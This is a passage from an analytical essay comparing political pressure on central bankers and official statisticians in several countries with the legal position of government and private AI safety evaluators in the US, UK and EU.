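His successor was Shaktikanta Das, a former senior official in the finance ministry. The bank's committee cut the policy rate from 6.5% to 6.25% in February 2019 and to 5.15% by October. Inflation was about 2% at the start of the year, well below the target of 4%, so Patel might have made some of these cuts himself. The transfer of reserves is stronger evidence of political influence, because the government had asked for it. In August 2019 the bank transferred a record 1.76 trillion rupees to the government, more than three times the previous year's amount. However, an expert panel under a former governor had recommended the formula, so even this may have been sound policy.

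### Brazil from 2023: a governor who finished his term

Brazil gave its central bank legal protection from political interference in 2021. The governor and the eight other directors serve fixed four-year terms. The governor's term starts halfway through the president's, so a new president must work with his predecessor's choice for two years. The president can dismiss a governor for poor performance only if it is proven and repeated, and an absolute majority of the Senate approves.

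Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president of Brazil in January 2023, when the policy rate was 13.75%. His rival Jair Bolsonaro had appointed the central bank's governor, Roberto Campos Neto. Lula called central bank independence nonsense and attacked Campos Neto repeatedly for two years. Some of his criticism was reasonable. By mid-2023 inflation had fallen to just over 3%, more than ten points below the policy rate. Campos Neto had also voted in the 2022 election wearing the yellow football shirt that Bolsonaro's supporters had adopted, which was unwise for an official who wanted to be seen as neutral.

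The committee began cutting rates in August 2023 and had lowered its rate to 10.5% by May 2024. Lower inflation is enough to explain the cuts. At the first one, Campos Neto joined Lula's two new directors in a five-to-four majority for a cut of half a percentage point instead of a quarter. In May 2024 all four of Lula's appointees wanted another half-point cut, but Campos Neto and the other four directors outvoted them and cut by a quarter. He served until his term ended on 31 December 2024, when the committee was already raising rates again.

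Lula replaced him with Gabriel Galípolo, a former deputy to his finance minister. Under Galípolo the rate rose from 12.25% to 15% in less than six months. The first two rises were not his choice alone, since the committee had announced them in December, with his vote as a director. Inflation was about 5% against a target of 3%, so a cut would have been hard to defend. Investors had also begun to suspect, after the split vote in May, that Lula's appointees would tolerate higher inflation, which gave Galípolo a reason to prove them wrong.

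In Brazil, as in the United States under Warsh, the president got the governor he wanted and then saw rates rise while inflation was above target. For two years, the law kept Lula from doing more than complain about Campos Neto. It is less clear that the law determined what Campos Neto's successor did.

Lula also had a lawful way to justify lower rates, which he did not use. Two of his ministers and the governor make up the council that sets Brazil's inflation target, and the ministers could have outvoted the governor to raise it. In June 2023 the council kept the target at 3%. Raising it would have been a legitimate and open override, but Lula would have had to take the blame for the inflation.

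### Canada, 1961: an override in writing

In 1961 Canadian law was unclear about who was responsible for monetary policy. James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada, kept interest rates high while unemployment was about 7%, and a group of economists had publicly asked the government to remove him. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government had long said that monetary policy was the bank's business, which let the government avoid blame for the unemployment. In May 1961 it asked Coyne to resign, seven months before his term ended. One of its complaints was the pension of $25,000 a year that the bank's directors had approved for him.

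Coyne refused. By law he held office during good behaviour, so the government introduced a bill whose only substantive clause declared his post vacant. Its majority in the House of Commons passed the bill without letting Coyne testify. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, heard him in committee and rejected the bill in July. Coyne then resigned, satisfied that he had cleared his name.

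A veto player had prevented Coyne's dismissal, but the government got a new governor within days. Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, made his terms clear when he took office. The bank would run monetary policy, but if the government seriously disagreed, it should have the right to tell the bank what policy to follow and should take responsibility for that policy.

Since 1967, the Bank of Canada Act has allowed the finance minister to give the governor a written directive after consulting the governor and obtaining the cabinet's approval. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period. The government has to publish it at once in the official gazette and present it to Parliament. Most observers expect a governor who receives a directive to resign, which makes issuing one more embarrassing.

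Australia and New Zealand have similar rules, with differences that matter:

- Under section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959, the treasurer and the bank must first try to agree. If they fail, the government can set the policy by order, but it has to give Parliament the bank's written objections along with its own reasons.
- New Zealand's 1989 law let the government replace the bank's economic objective for up to twelve months by a published order. The bank then still chose the interest rate that would achieve the new objective.

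The Australian rule is the best of these for voters, because they can read both sides of the argument. New Zealand's version leaves the technical decision with the bank, which makes it harder for a minister to order a particular rate cut just before an election.

No government in the three countries is known to have used its power. In September 2024 the Australian Greens demanded that the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, use section 11 to lower interest rates, and he refused. In 2023 an official review had recommended abolishing the power, but Parliament kept it.

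Nobody has used these powers, perhaps because publication deters ministers, as the Canadian drafters hoped, or because central bankers give way early enough that ministers don't need to issue an order, as Lohmann's model predicts. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the absence of orders doesn't show how much each one contributes.

Governments can also put pressure on a central bank without publishing an override. In 1994 a new Canadian government did not reappoint John Crow, a governor known for his strictness on inflation, when his term ended. Adrian Orr, the governor of New Zealand's central bank, resigned in 2025 in a dispute over the bank's funding. A rule that makes overrides public therefore works best if the law also protects the institution's budget and makes it hard for the government to control appointments.

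India's section 7 shows a risk of copying such a power for an AI safety evaluator. The section also lets the government overrule officials without dismissing them, but the government doesn't have to publish its directions, so it can privately threaten to issue one.

### The cases compared

Redrado, Patel and Coyne all resigned, although courts or senators had intervened on behalf of two of them. Powell and Cook stayed in office. A for-cause rule can stop a president from dismissing a governor, but the governor may still choose to resign, and an official with only a few months left has little to gain from a fight. Longer terms give governors more reason to stay, as does a quick injunction that the police will obey.

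The successor's policy seems to depend on the state of the economy as well as on the law. Interest rates fell after Patel left, when inflation was below target, and rose under Galípolo and Warsh, when inflation was above it. In Argentina, where the dispute was over money the government wanted immediately, the new governor delivered it within a month. An appointee can apparently disappoint the president more easily when economic data support the decision.

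| Case | Legal protection | Courts | Method of attack | Who kept the post | What policy did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns, United States, 1971–72 | For-cause rule | Strong, but not involved | Private pressure, leaks, hints about appointments | Burns stayed | Eased before the election, perhaps because of the pressure |
| Redrado, Argentina, 2010 | Removal only for misconduct or breach of duty, after advice from Congress | Fast, but police locked him out | Dismissal by emergency decree | Reinstated, then resigned | Successor released the reserves |
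| Patel, India, 2018 | Very little; the government could dismiss or direct him | Strong, but not involved | Threat of a direction | Resigned | Rates fell and the bank paid more to the government, with ordinary reasons for both |
| Campos Neto, Brazil, 2023–24 | Fixed, staggered terms; Senate must approve removal | Strong; had upheld the law in 2021 | Public attacks | Finished his term | Cuts as inflation fell, then rises that continued under Lula's appointee |
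| Coyne, Canada, 1961 | Seven-year term during good behaviour | Strong, but the Senate decided the matter | Bill to declare his post vacant | Won in the Senate, then resigned | Eased under his successor until a currency crisis in 1962 |
| Turkey, 2019–24 | Narrow grounds for removal, but the president alone appointed | Too slow or unwilling | Serial dismissals | None of the five governors | Rates fell after two departures and rose after three |
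| United States, 2025–26 | For-cause rule, staggered terms, committee | Strong, with an injunction | Public demands, criminal investigation, attempted dismissal | Powell stayed as governor; Cook still in office in early December 2026 | Three cuts in late 2025, then a rise in September 2026 |

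## Officials dismissed for the figures they published

A central bank's decisions take effect directly. When the Fed raises its rate, loans become more expensive even for people who think the Fed is wrong. A statistics office only reports findings, such as last month's inflation, and others decide what to do about them. AI safety evaluators also mostly report findings, so the treatment of statisticians is a closer guide to evaluators' prospects than the treatment of central bankers.

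When Erdoğan replaced central bank governors who had kept rates high, he got lower rates. A government that replaces its statisticians can get a lower inflation figure, but this does not change what shoppers pay. The government benefits only while people act on the figure, because they believe it or because a contract obliges them to. Outsiders may also be able to show that the figure is false by measuring inflation themselves, whereas they can only argue that an interest rate decision is unwise.

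### Argentina replaces its price statisticians

Argentina's inflation rose above 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. President Néstor Kirchner, whose wife and successor later dismissed Redrado, wanted it below 10% and gave the task to Guillermo Moreno, his secretary of domestic trade. High inflation was expensive for the government because about 40% of its debt was linked to the price index, according to *Argentine Peso Yields Surge on Inflation Manipulation Concern*, a news report from the time. Wage rises in all major industries also depended on the index.

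Graciela Bevacqua ran the consumer price department at INDEC, the national statistics institute. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, reports that Kirchner ordered her replacement because she refused to hand over information about the businesses where INDEC collected prices. A government that knows which shops are in the sample can press just those shops to hold their prices down, and the index will be too low without anyone altering a number. Bevacqua left on 29 January 2007. Her successor, Beatriz Paglieri, was close to the economy minister.

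INDEC was legally autonomous, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). But Bevacqua was a department head, so a law that protected only the head of the institute would not have helped her. The American Statistical Association (2012) complained to Argentina's embassy that the government had replaced the entire staff responsible for the price index, apparently for political reasons.

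Critics soon found specific faults in INDEC's data. La Nación's *Acusan al Gobierno de manipular datos del Indec* reports that INDEC counted only the 2% increase for private health insurance plans with a co-payment, although people who wanted to keep their existing plan had to pay 20% more. One critic said that INDEC had also replaced sampled prices with official ones in the recreation category, against its own rules and without announcing it.

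### Measuring inflation from supermarket websites

INDEC reported inflation of 8.5% for 2007, while a group of its displaced experts put it at about 22%. These experts knew how to build the index, but they also had a grievance. The government dismissed private estimates, saying their samples were small and unrepresentative.

Cavallo (2013) answered this objection well in *Online and official price indexes*. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded daily prices for every product on the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina and four other Latin American countries, which averaged about 20,000 products each. He then followed the official method as closely as he could, averaging the price changes within each category and combining the categories with the official weights.

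Within a category he used the geometric mean. Suppose one kind of milk goes up by 10% and another doesn't change. The mean change is √(1.10 × 1.00) = 1.049, a rise of 4.9%. If milk has 40% of the weight and bread, which went up by 2%, has the other 60%, the index rises by 0.4 × 4.9 + 0.6 × 2, or about 3.2%. (The numbers are invented.)

He compared the result with the official index for the same categories. These are the average annual rates for three of the countries:

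| Country | Online inflation | Official inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Inflation calculated from online prices also matched the official rate well in Brazil and Colombia. The results for the other countries are the most persuasive part of the study, because they show that prices from one supermarket's website are usually enough to reproduce the official rate, even when inflation is very high.

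Cavallo also tested innocent explanations for the gap in Argentina. He got a similar result from a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers. An index of the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point also gave a similar result, because the shop raised their prices quickly once the controls ended. When he copied the official basket of 45 basic foods, its price rose by 91% online, compared with 31% in the official figures. Online prices could in theory have drifted away from those on the shelves, but the main online index doubled while the official index rose by 35%. For drift to explain that gap, online customers would have had to end up paying about half as much again as people in the same supermarket's aisles.

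The categories in the study make up just under half of Argentina's price index, so 20% is only a rough estimate of overall inflation. But the study compares the same categories on both sides, and the gap is far too large to be an accident.

The official rate rose and fell in step with the online one, at roughly a third of its size. When Cavallo built an index from one third of each day's online inflation, it closely resembled INDEC's. He therefore suspects that somebody changed the totals at the end of the process, where only a handful of people see them. If so, the published figure could have been wrong even though most of the price collectors did honest work. The early complaints concerned individual categories, however, so the government may have altered both the categories and the totals.

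### What falsification cost

A government that understates inflation pays less on inflation-linked debt. A bond worth 1,000 pesos in October 2007 would have grown to 1,350 pesos by March 2011 if it had followed the official supermarket index, and to 2,000 pesos if it had followed the online index.

Ten days after Bevacqua's removal, MercoPress' *Credibility blow to Kirchner's price controls policy* (2007) described a rise in country risk, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a particular government. The market penalty was more direct than it would be in most countries, because the false figure itself cost bondholders money, but the government still didn't stop. Cavallo thinks the government's savings were negligible compared with the damage, and that it probably meant to hide a temporary rise in inflation and then found it ever harder to admit what it had done.

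Other official figures depended on the price index. Recalculating them with online prices raises the share of Argentines in poverty in 2011 from 9.9% to 25.9%, and lowers annual economic growth in March 2011 from the official 10% to about 0.5%, though Cavallo calls the growth figure a rough estimate. The government doesn't seem to have believed its own inflation figures either, since it raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012.

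A London court awarded €1.33 billion to holders of securities linked to Argentina's GDP, and the award survived an appeal in 2024, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024) reports. The award doesn't prove that Argentina falsified its GDP data, because Picken (2023), in the original judgment, *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, decided the case on the wording of one contract clause and did not consider whether Argentina had produced the data in bad faith.

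### From suspicion to repair

In early 2011 the government began targeting people who published other inflation estimates. By July it had fined at least nine research firms 500,000 pesos each, about $122,000, according to MercoPress' *Argentina files criminal charges against consulting firm for publishing inflation data* (2011). The American Statistical Association traces the legal basis for the fines to Argentina's military dictatorship. Many firms stopped publishing and sent their estimates to opposition members of Congress, who issued a combined figure without naming the firms. Seven provinces, which depended on the national government for money, announced they would stop publishing their own inflation figures.

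The courts eventually sided with the forecasters. Marval's *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013) reports that four of the court's five chambers had revoked fines by May 2013. In October, the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's appeals in three of the cases. By then the fines had discouraged publication for more than two years. Cavallo was much harder to stop because he could collect prices from abroad.

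| Event | Date | Time since Bevacqua's removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors react | February 2007 | 10 days |
| Displaced staff publish their estimate for 2007 | January 2008 | 1 year |
| Cavallo starts a website with daily inflation figures | March 2008 | 14 months |
| The IMF finds Argentina in breach of its duty to supply accurate data | July 2011 | 4 years 5 months |
| The IMF censures Argentina | February 2013 | 6 years |
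| A new government takes office and ends the manipulation | December 2015 | 8 years 10 months |
| The IMF lifts the censure | November 2016 | 9 years 9 months |

In July 2011 the IMF (2011) welcomed Argentina's promise to work with IMF staff on better data. Cavallo thought such cooperation was just a way to avoid sanctions. The IMF (2013) censured Argentina after finding too little progress, and gave it until late September to correct the data. The government introduced a new price index only in early 2014. According to Central Banking's *'Cornered' Argentina introduces new inflation index*, it showed prices rising by 3.7% in January alone, more than three times the official monthly rate of a year earlier. Outside pressure probably had some effect, but the data were fully repaired only after voters had changed the government.

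When Bevacqua came back to INDEC, she found the price index "destroyed", as she told Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine. She estimated that a credible new one would take about eight months. In February 2016 the new government removed her because she refused to produce it in two months. The IMF (2016) accepted the repaired index that November. Evidently an honest government can also put a statistician under pressure if it wants a good figure sooner than she can produce one.

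### The United States: a dismissal without false figures, so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the main US figures on jobs and prices. Its jobs report for July 2025 showed weak growth and very large downward revisions for May and June. Revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late. On the day the report came out, Trump called the figures "RIGGED" without offering evidence and dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer.

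The law gave her almost no basis for challenging her dismissal. The U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* sets the commissioner's term at four years "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal. The term therefore limits how long a commissioner can serve without guaranteeing any minimum.

Trump's first choice for a successor was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the BLS. Smith reports in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* that the White House withdrew the nomination after sensing that Antoni lacked the votes in the Senate. William Wiatrowski, the bureau's longtime deputy commissioner, ran it for a year. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015 who had been on leave to work at the White House. Gurley and Ackerman report in *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics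 agency whose chief he fired* that William Beach, commissioner during Trump's first term, was "relieved" by the choice. The 51 to 47 vote covered dozens of nominees at once, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto.

There is good evidence that nobody has falsified the main figures, because the BLS has published numbers that a government falsifying the data would hardly have let through. After McEntarfer's dismissal, it reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that hours before the confirmation vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. The last jobs report before the midterm elections initially showed a gain of only 29,000 jobs for September.

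The report for October, published after the elections, showed a gain of 165,000 jobs, more than twice what forecasters expected. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion column, attributes the surprise to thin resources and statistical noise rather than falsification. Forecasts in 2026 had missed by about 88,000 jobs on average, in both directions. Falsifying the figures would also have been more useful to the government before the elections.

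Small distortions are harder to rule out. According to the same column, a monthly change of less than about 122,000 jobs is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If somebody added 50,000 jobs to every monthly report, no single report would look odd. But after a year the total would be 600,000 too high, and the bureau checks its survey every year against records that employers file for unemployment insurance. To hide the error, whoever did this would have to falsify those records as well or stop the check.

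Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the bureau, told Straight Arrow News in May 2026 that she and other outside experts were watching the data closely, were in contact with current staff and had seen no evidence of manipulation (*Trump claims US economic data is 'rigged'*). The contact with staff is valuable because they could notice a changed total that outsiders would miss.

McEntarfer's case is almost the reverse of Burns's, because she lost her job but the bureau's findings seem to have survived. The most obvious difference from Argentina is that Kirchner's government replaced the people who calculated the index, while the BLS commissioner is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 staff. Matsumoto promised that career staff would have to approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance. But Trump may never have tried to change a figure, so these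 safeguards may still be untested.

Statisticians' protections against dismissal may also become weaker. In February 2026 the administration issued a rule that lets it dismiss career officials in policy roles at will. *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it had moved about 8,000 officials into the new category by June, and the number could eventually reach 50,000. If one of these officials reports misconduct, their own agency investigates the complaint. Groshen argues that statisticians have no policy role, but fears the administration will apply the rule to them anyway.

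The clearest damage so far is that the bureau is producing less data. At the start of 2026, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant. It had cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left the country without an unemployment rate for October, for the first time in the bureau's history. Most of this has nothing to do with McEntarfer's dismissal, and the bureau's funding had been shrinking under presidents of both parties. But a government that dislikes a finding can partly avoid it, without anyone lying, by making the measurement less accurate or less frequent.

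### Turkey: a gap that proves less

Erdoğan can dismiss the head of Turkey's statistics office, TÜİK, at will. On 29 January 2022 he replaced Sait Erdal Dinçer, who had held the post for less than a year. A few weeks earlier, TÜİK had reported inflation of 36% for December. Opposition politicians said this was far too low, while Erdoğan reportedly complained in private that it was too high. Earlier in January, Dinçer had told a newspaper that hundreds of his colleagues would not keep quiet if the office published a rate very different from what they had calculated.

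The official inflation rate kept rising until October, even if Erdoğan wanted a new head who would keep it down. It may still have understated inflation. ENAG, an independent group, put inflation for December 2021 at about 83%, more than twice the official figure.

ENAG's figures are weaker evidence than Cavallo's, though both rely heavily on online prices. Cavallo showed that his method reproduced official inflation in four other countries, whereas ENAG measures only Turkey. ENAG's rates also have consequences that are hard to believe. At the November 2026 rates (44.57% for ENAG and 30.08% for TÜİK), prices after a year would be about 11% higher on ENAG's measure than on TÜİK's. If the prices used to calculate GDP were understated by the same amount, official growth of 3% would really be a fall of about 7%. One such year is possible, but several in a row would mean an economic collapse that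 nobody could overlook. Cavallo's correction for Argentina gives more plausible growth of −4%, 5% and 0.5% in successive years.

So ENAG probably overstates inflation, though TÜİK may understate it as well. TÜİK made the question harder to settle by filing a criminal complaint against ENAG in 2021 and by ending publication, in 2022, of the average prices of individual goods in its basket, which outsiders could have compared with shop prices. An office that reported honestly might resent a rival it considered incompetent, but it would have little reason to withhold those prices. Dinçer's dismissal and the missing data justify suspicion of the official figures but don't prove that anyone falsified them.

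Inflation is also one of the easier official findings to check, because anyone can see shop prices. Unemployment is much harder, since the US rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that few private groups could afford to repeat. To check a finding about an AI model, outsiders would need access to the model, which its developer may control. Even a convincing check doesn't stop the official figure from having legal effect. Argentina's inflation-linked bonds kept paying according to INDEC's index for years after investors had stopped believing it.

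## The legal position of AI safety evaluators

Three public bodies could plausibly receive an order to clear a dangerous AI model: a US centre inside the Commerce Department, the UK AI Security Institute, and the European Union's AI Office. The American and British bodies test models only with the developer's permission and can't stop a release. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market since 2 August 2026.

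### The US centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents whose wording isn't set by statute. The centre has no founding statute, so its name was easy to change.

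NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list includes no power to demand access to a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Another listed task is guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A commerce secretary who wanted an American model cleared could therefore correctly say that helping American companies is part of the centre's job.

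The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary testing framework. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump postponed signing it because he didn't want to hinder the American lead over China, CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press. The final order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

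The order also gives the main judgement to the director of the National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, rather than the centre, which it doesn't mention by name. The NSA director decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model", and NIST's director is only one of several officials to consult. A model that crosses that threshold only qualifies for the voluntary review. So no US official can yet make a threshold finding that legally stops anything, and an instruction to clear a model would in practice be an instruction to change a report or keep it secret.

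### The centre since April 2026

The centre's director lost his job in April 2026, within days of being hired (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then. Raman is also an under secretary of commerce, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at any time. Two departures in four months would be high turnover even for Argentina's central bank, though Fall's reasons for leaving may have had nothing to do with politics.

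The administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre has still published some work. NIST lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, about a week after the reported order, and the centre has also published guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing.

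A public report on how well a model finds software vulnerabilities could help attackers, so there is a reasonable case for secrecy. But secrecy would also keep outsiders from noticing if somebody had altered a finding. Cavallo could compare Argentina's inflation figures with shop prices because the figures were public.

The rules for testing are secret too. The administration finished its framework by early August, and neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

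In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

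Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring attention and money to the centre, which gets only $10 million a year. Nobody has produced evidence of an altered finding, but the changes do bring the people who test models closer to the people who want American companies to win.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The appointment came five days after Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, the force answers to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to write a report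 on risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. By November the administration hadn't said how it would check whether companies were keeping to the accord.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it in 2023 without an act of Parliament and could close it the same way. Its head is a civil servant with no fixed term in statute. A dismissed head might win compensation under ordinary employment law, but British tribunals rarely order an employer to take someone back.

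The department funds the institute from its own budget, at roughly eight times what the American centre gets. This pays for more staff and more tests, but it doesn't give the institute legal protection. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it has no power to stop a release. It regularly publishes research and test results, but no statute gives it the final decision on publication, so the main risks to a minister who wanted to hold back a report would be a leak or a resignation.

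In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI in public services. The institute's remaining mission covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, where a threshold finding is most likely, so none of this is evidence of softer testing. But the department that employs the testers also wants to attract the companies whose models they test. If the department and its testers never clash in public, that will be as hard to interpret as the long, quiet terms of Bank of England governors before 1997.

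### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only one of the three backed by strong legal powers, although those powers belong to the Commission. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

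The EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so a bad test result doesn't block the release by itself. The Commission has to decide to act on the result, and the developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, much as they do for the ECB. If a French or German minister wanted a domestic company's model cleared, the law would support the Commission in refusing. The law offers much less protection if the Commission itself wants the model cleared. The AI Office is part of the Commission's administration, and its head is a Commission official. EU staff rules make it hard to fire officials, but their superiors can transfer them to another department, where they can no longer defend their findings.

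The AI Act provides one outside check by letting a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission may still decide to do nothing, but people outside its hierarchy will know about the warning.

### The components compared

| Component | US Federal Reserve | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
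| Legal basis | Own statute | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | AI Act, but the powers are the Commission's |
| Who chooses the head | President and Senate | The executive; NIST's director is acting head | The department | The Commission |
| Fixed term | 14 years for governors | None | None in statute | None in statute |
| Removal | Only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond | At will for the acting head | Ordinary employment law | Staff rules; transfer is easier |
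| Freedom from instruction | In effect, because a president can't dismiss governors over policy | None | None | From national governments, but not from the Commission |
| Money | Own income | $10 million a year in public funds | Department's budget | EU budget |
| Decision by committee | Twelve voters on interest rates | No | No | Commissioners decide jointly |
| Access to models | Not applicable | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines |
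| Publication | The Fed decides | The administration can stop it | Ministers can stop it | The Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |
| Can it stop a release? | Not applicable | No | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The American and British evaluators would score close to zero on Adrian and colleagues' questions about dismissal and appointment. They lack even the written rule against dismissal over policy that Turkey's central bank governors had when Erdoğan removed them.

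### Could Congress protect a US evaluator?

If Congress passed a law allowing the president to dismiss the head of an AI evaluator only for cause, the courts might not enforce it, because *Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes *Cook* as the only exception so far to this rule for high-level executive officers.

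The best argument for a protected evaluator is that it wouldn't exercise executive power. The Federal Trade Commission lost because it makes binding rules, penalises companies in its own proceedings and files lawsuits for the government, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains. A body that only tests models and publishes the results does none of these things. The Court also left the limits of executive power undefined.

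This argument gets weaker as the evaluator gets more powerful. If its finding legally stopped a release, the evaluator would be applying a legal standard to a private company, much as the Federal Trade Commission did. So Congress may have to choose between protecting the evaluator from dismissal and giving it the power to stop releases. It could try to do both by splitting the work. A protected body would make the finding, and a separate official, whom the president can dismiss, would order the company to stop. The president could still tell that official to do nothing, but if the law required publication of the finding, the public would see that the president had overridden it.

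A founding-era precedent might also help. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for one when it judges protections for other officials, as it looked to the early national banks. Steamboat inspection is a closer model than banking for a body that tests machines. In 1838, after many boiler explosions, Congress had federal district judges appoint steamboat inspectors and barred people with an interest in making steam engines from serving. But that was half a century after the founding, and Congress replaced the system in 1852. The power to appoint inspectors also doesn't settle who may dismiss them. A court that wanted to read *Cook* narrowly could easily set the steamboat law aside.

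The centre's national security work makes the case harder, because courts tend to defer to presidents in that area. The centre assesses foreign systems and works with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and government lawyers would argue that this is plainly executive work.

Some people will think Congress shouldn't protect an evaluator even if it can. By Tucker's standard, legislators should delegate only a clear goal that they can monitor. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Unelected testers are hard to hold to account if nobody agrees on what a good test is. This is a good reason to keep their mandate narrow, but it doesn't justify letting a president rewrite their results.

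Congress could also put the evaluator outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so such an evaluator could publish a threshold finding but couldn't enforce it. The branch an office belongs to may already matter in court. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress, has been able to keep working while she challenges her dismissal, although the Supreme Court said this wasn't a ruling on the merits.

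The law could also protect officials below the agency head, because the rule in *Slaughter* concerns agency heads. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court described an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. A chief tester, whose post would resemble Graciela Bevacqua's at Argentina's statistics institute, might qualify if the exception survives. The tester's boss could still refuse to publish the results, so the law would also need to require publication.

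If the head of an evaluator with enforcement powers were dismissed and sued, they would probably be out of office until the final judgment. *Cook* lets courts keep an official in office during a lawsuit, but only if the official is likely to win, among other conditions. In an earlier case about two dismissed members of other agencies, the Court kept them out during the lawsuit because it saw more harm in letting a removed officer go on exercising executive power than in keeping one out.

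Any such law would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

### Private evaluators

A president cannot dismiss the staff of a private evaluator, because they hold no public office. The firm also has a right to free speech. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so a government tester who publishes against orders has little constitutional defence. A private evaluator has much stronger protection unless it has signed a confidentiality agreement, which developers may well demand.

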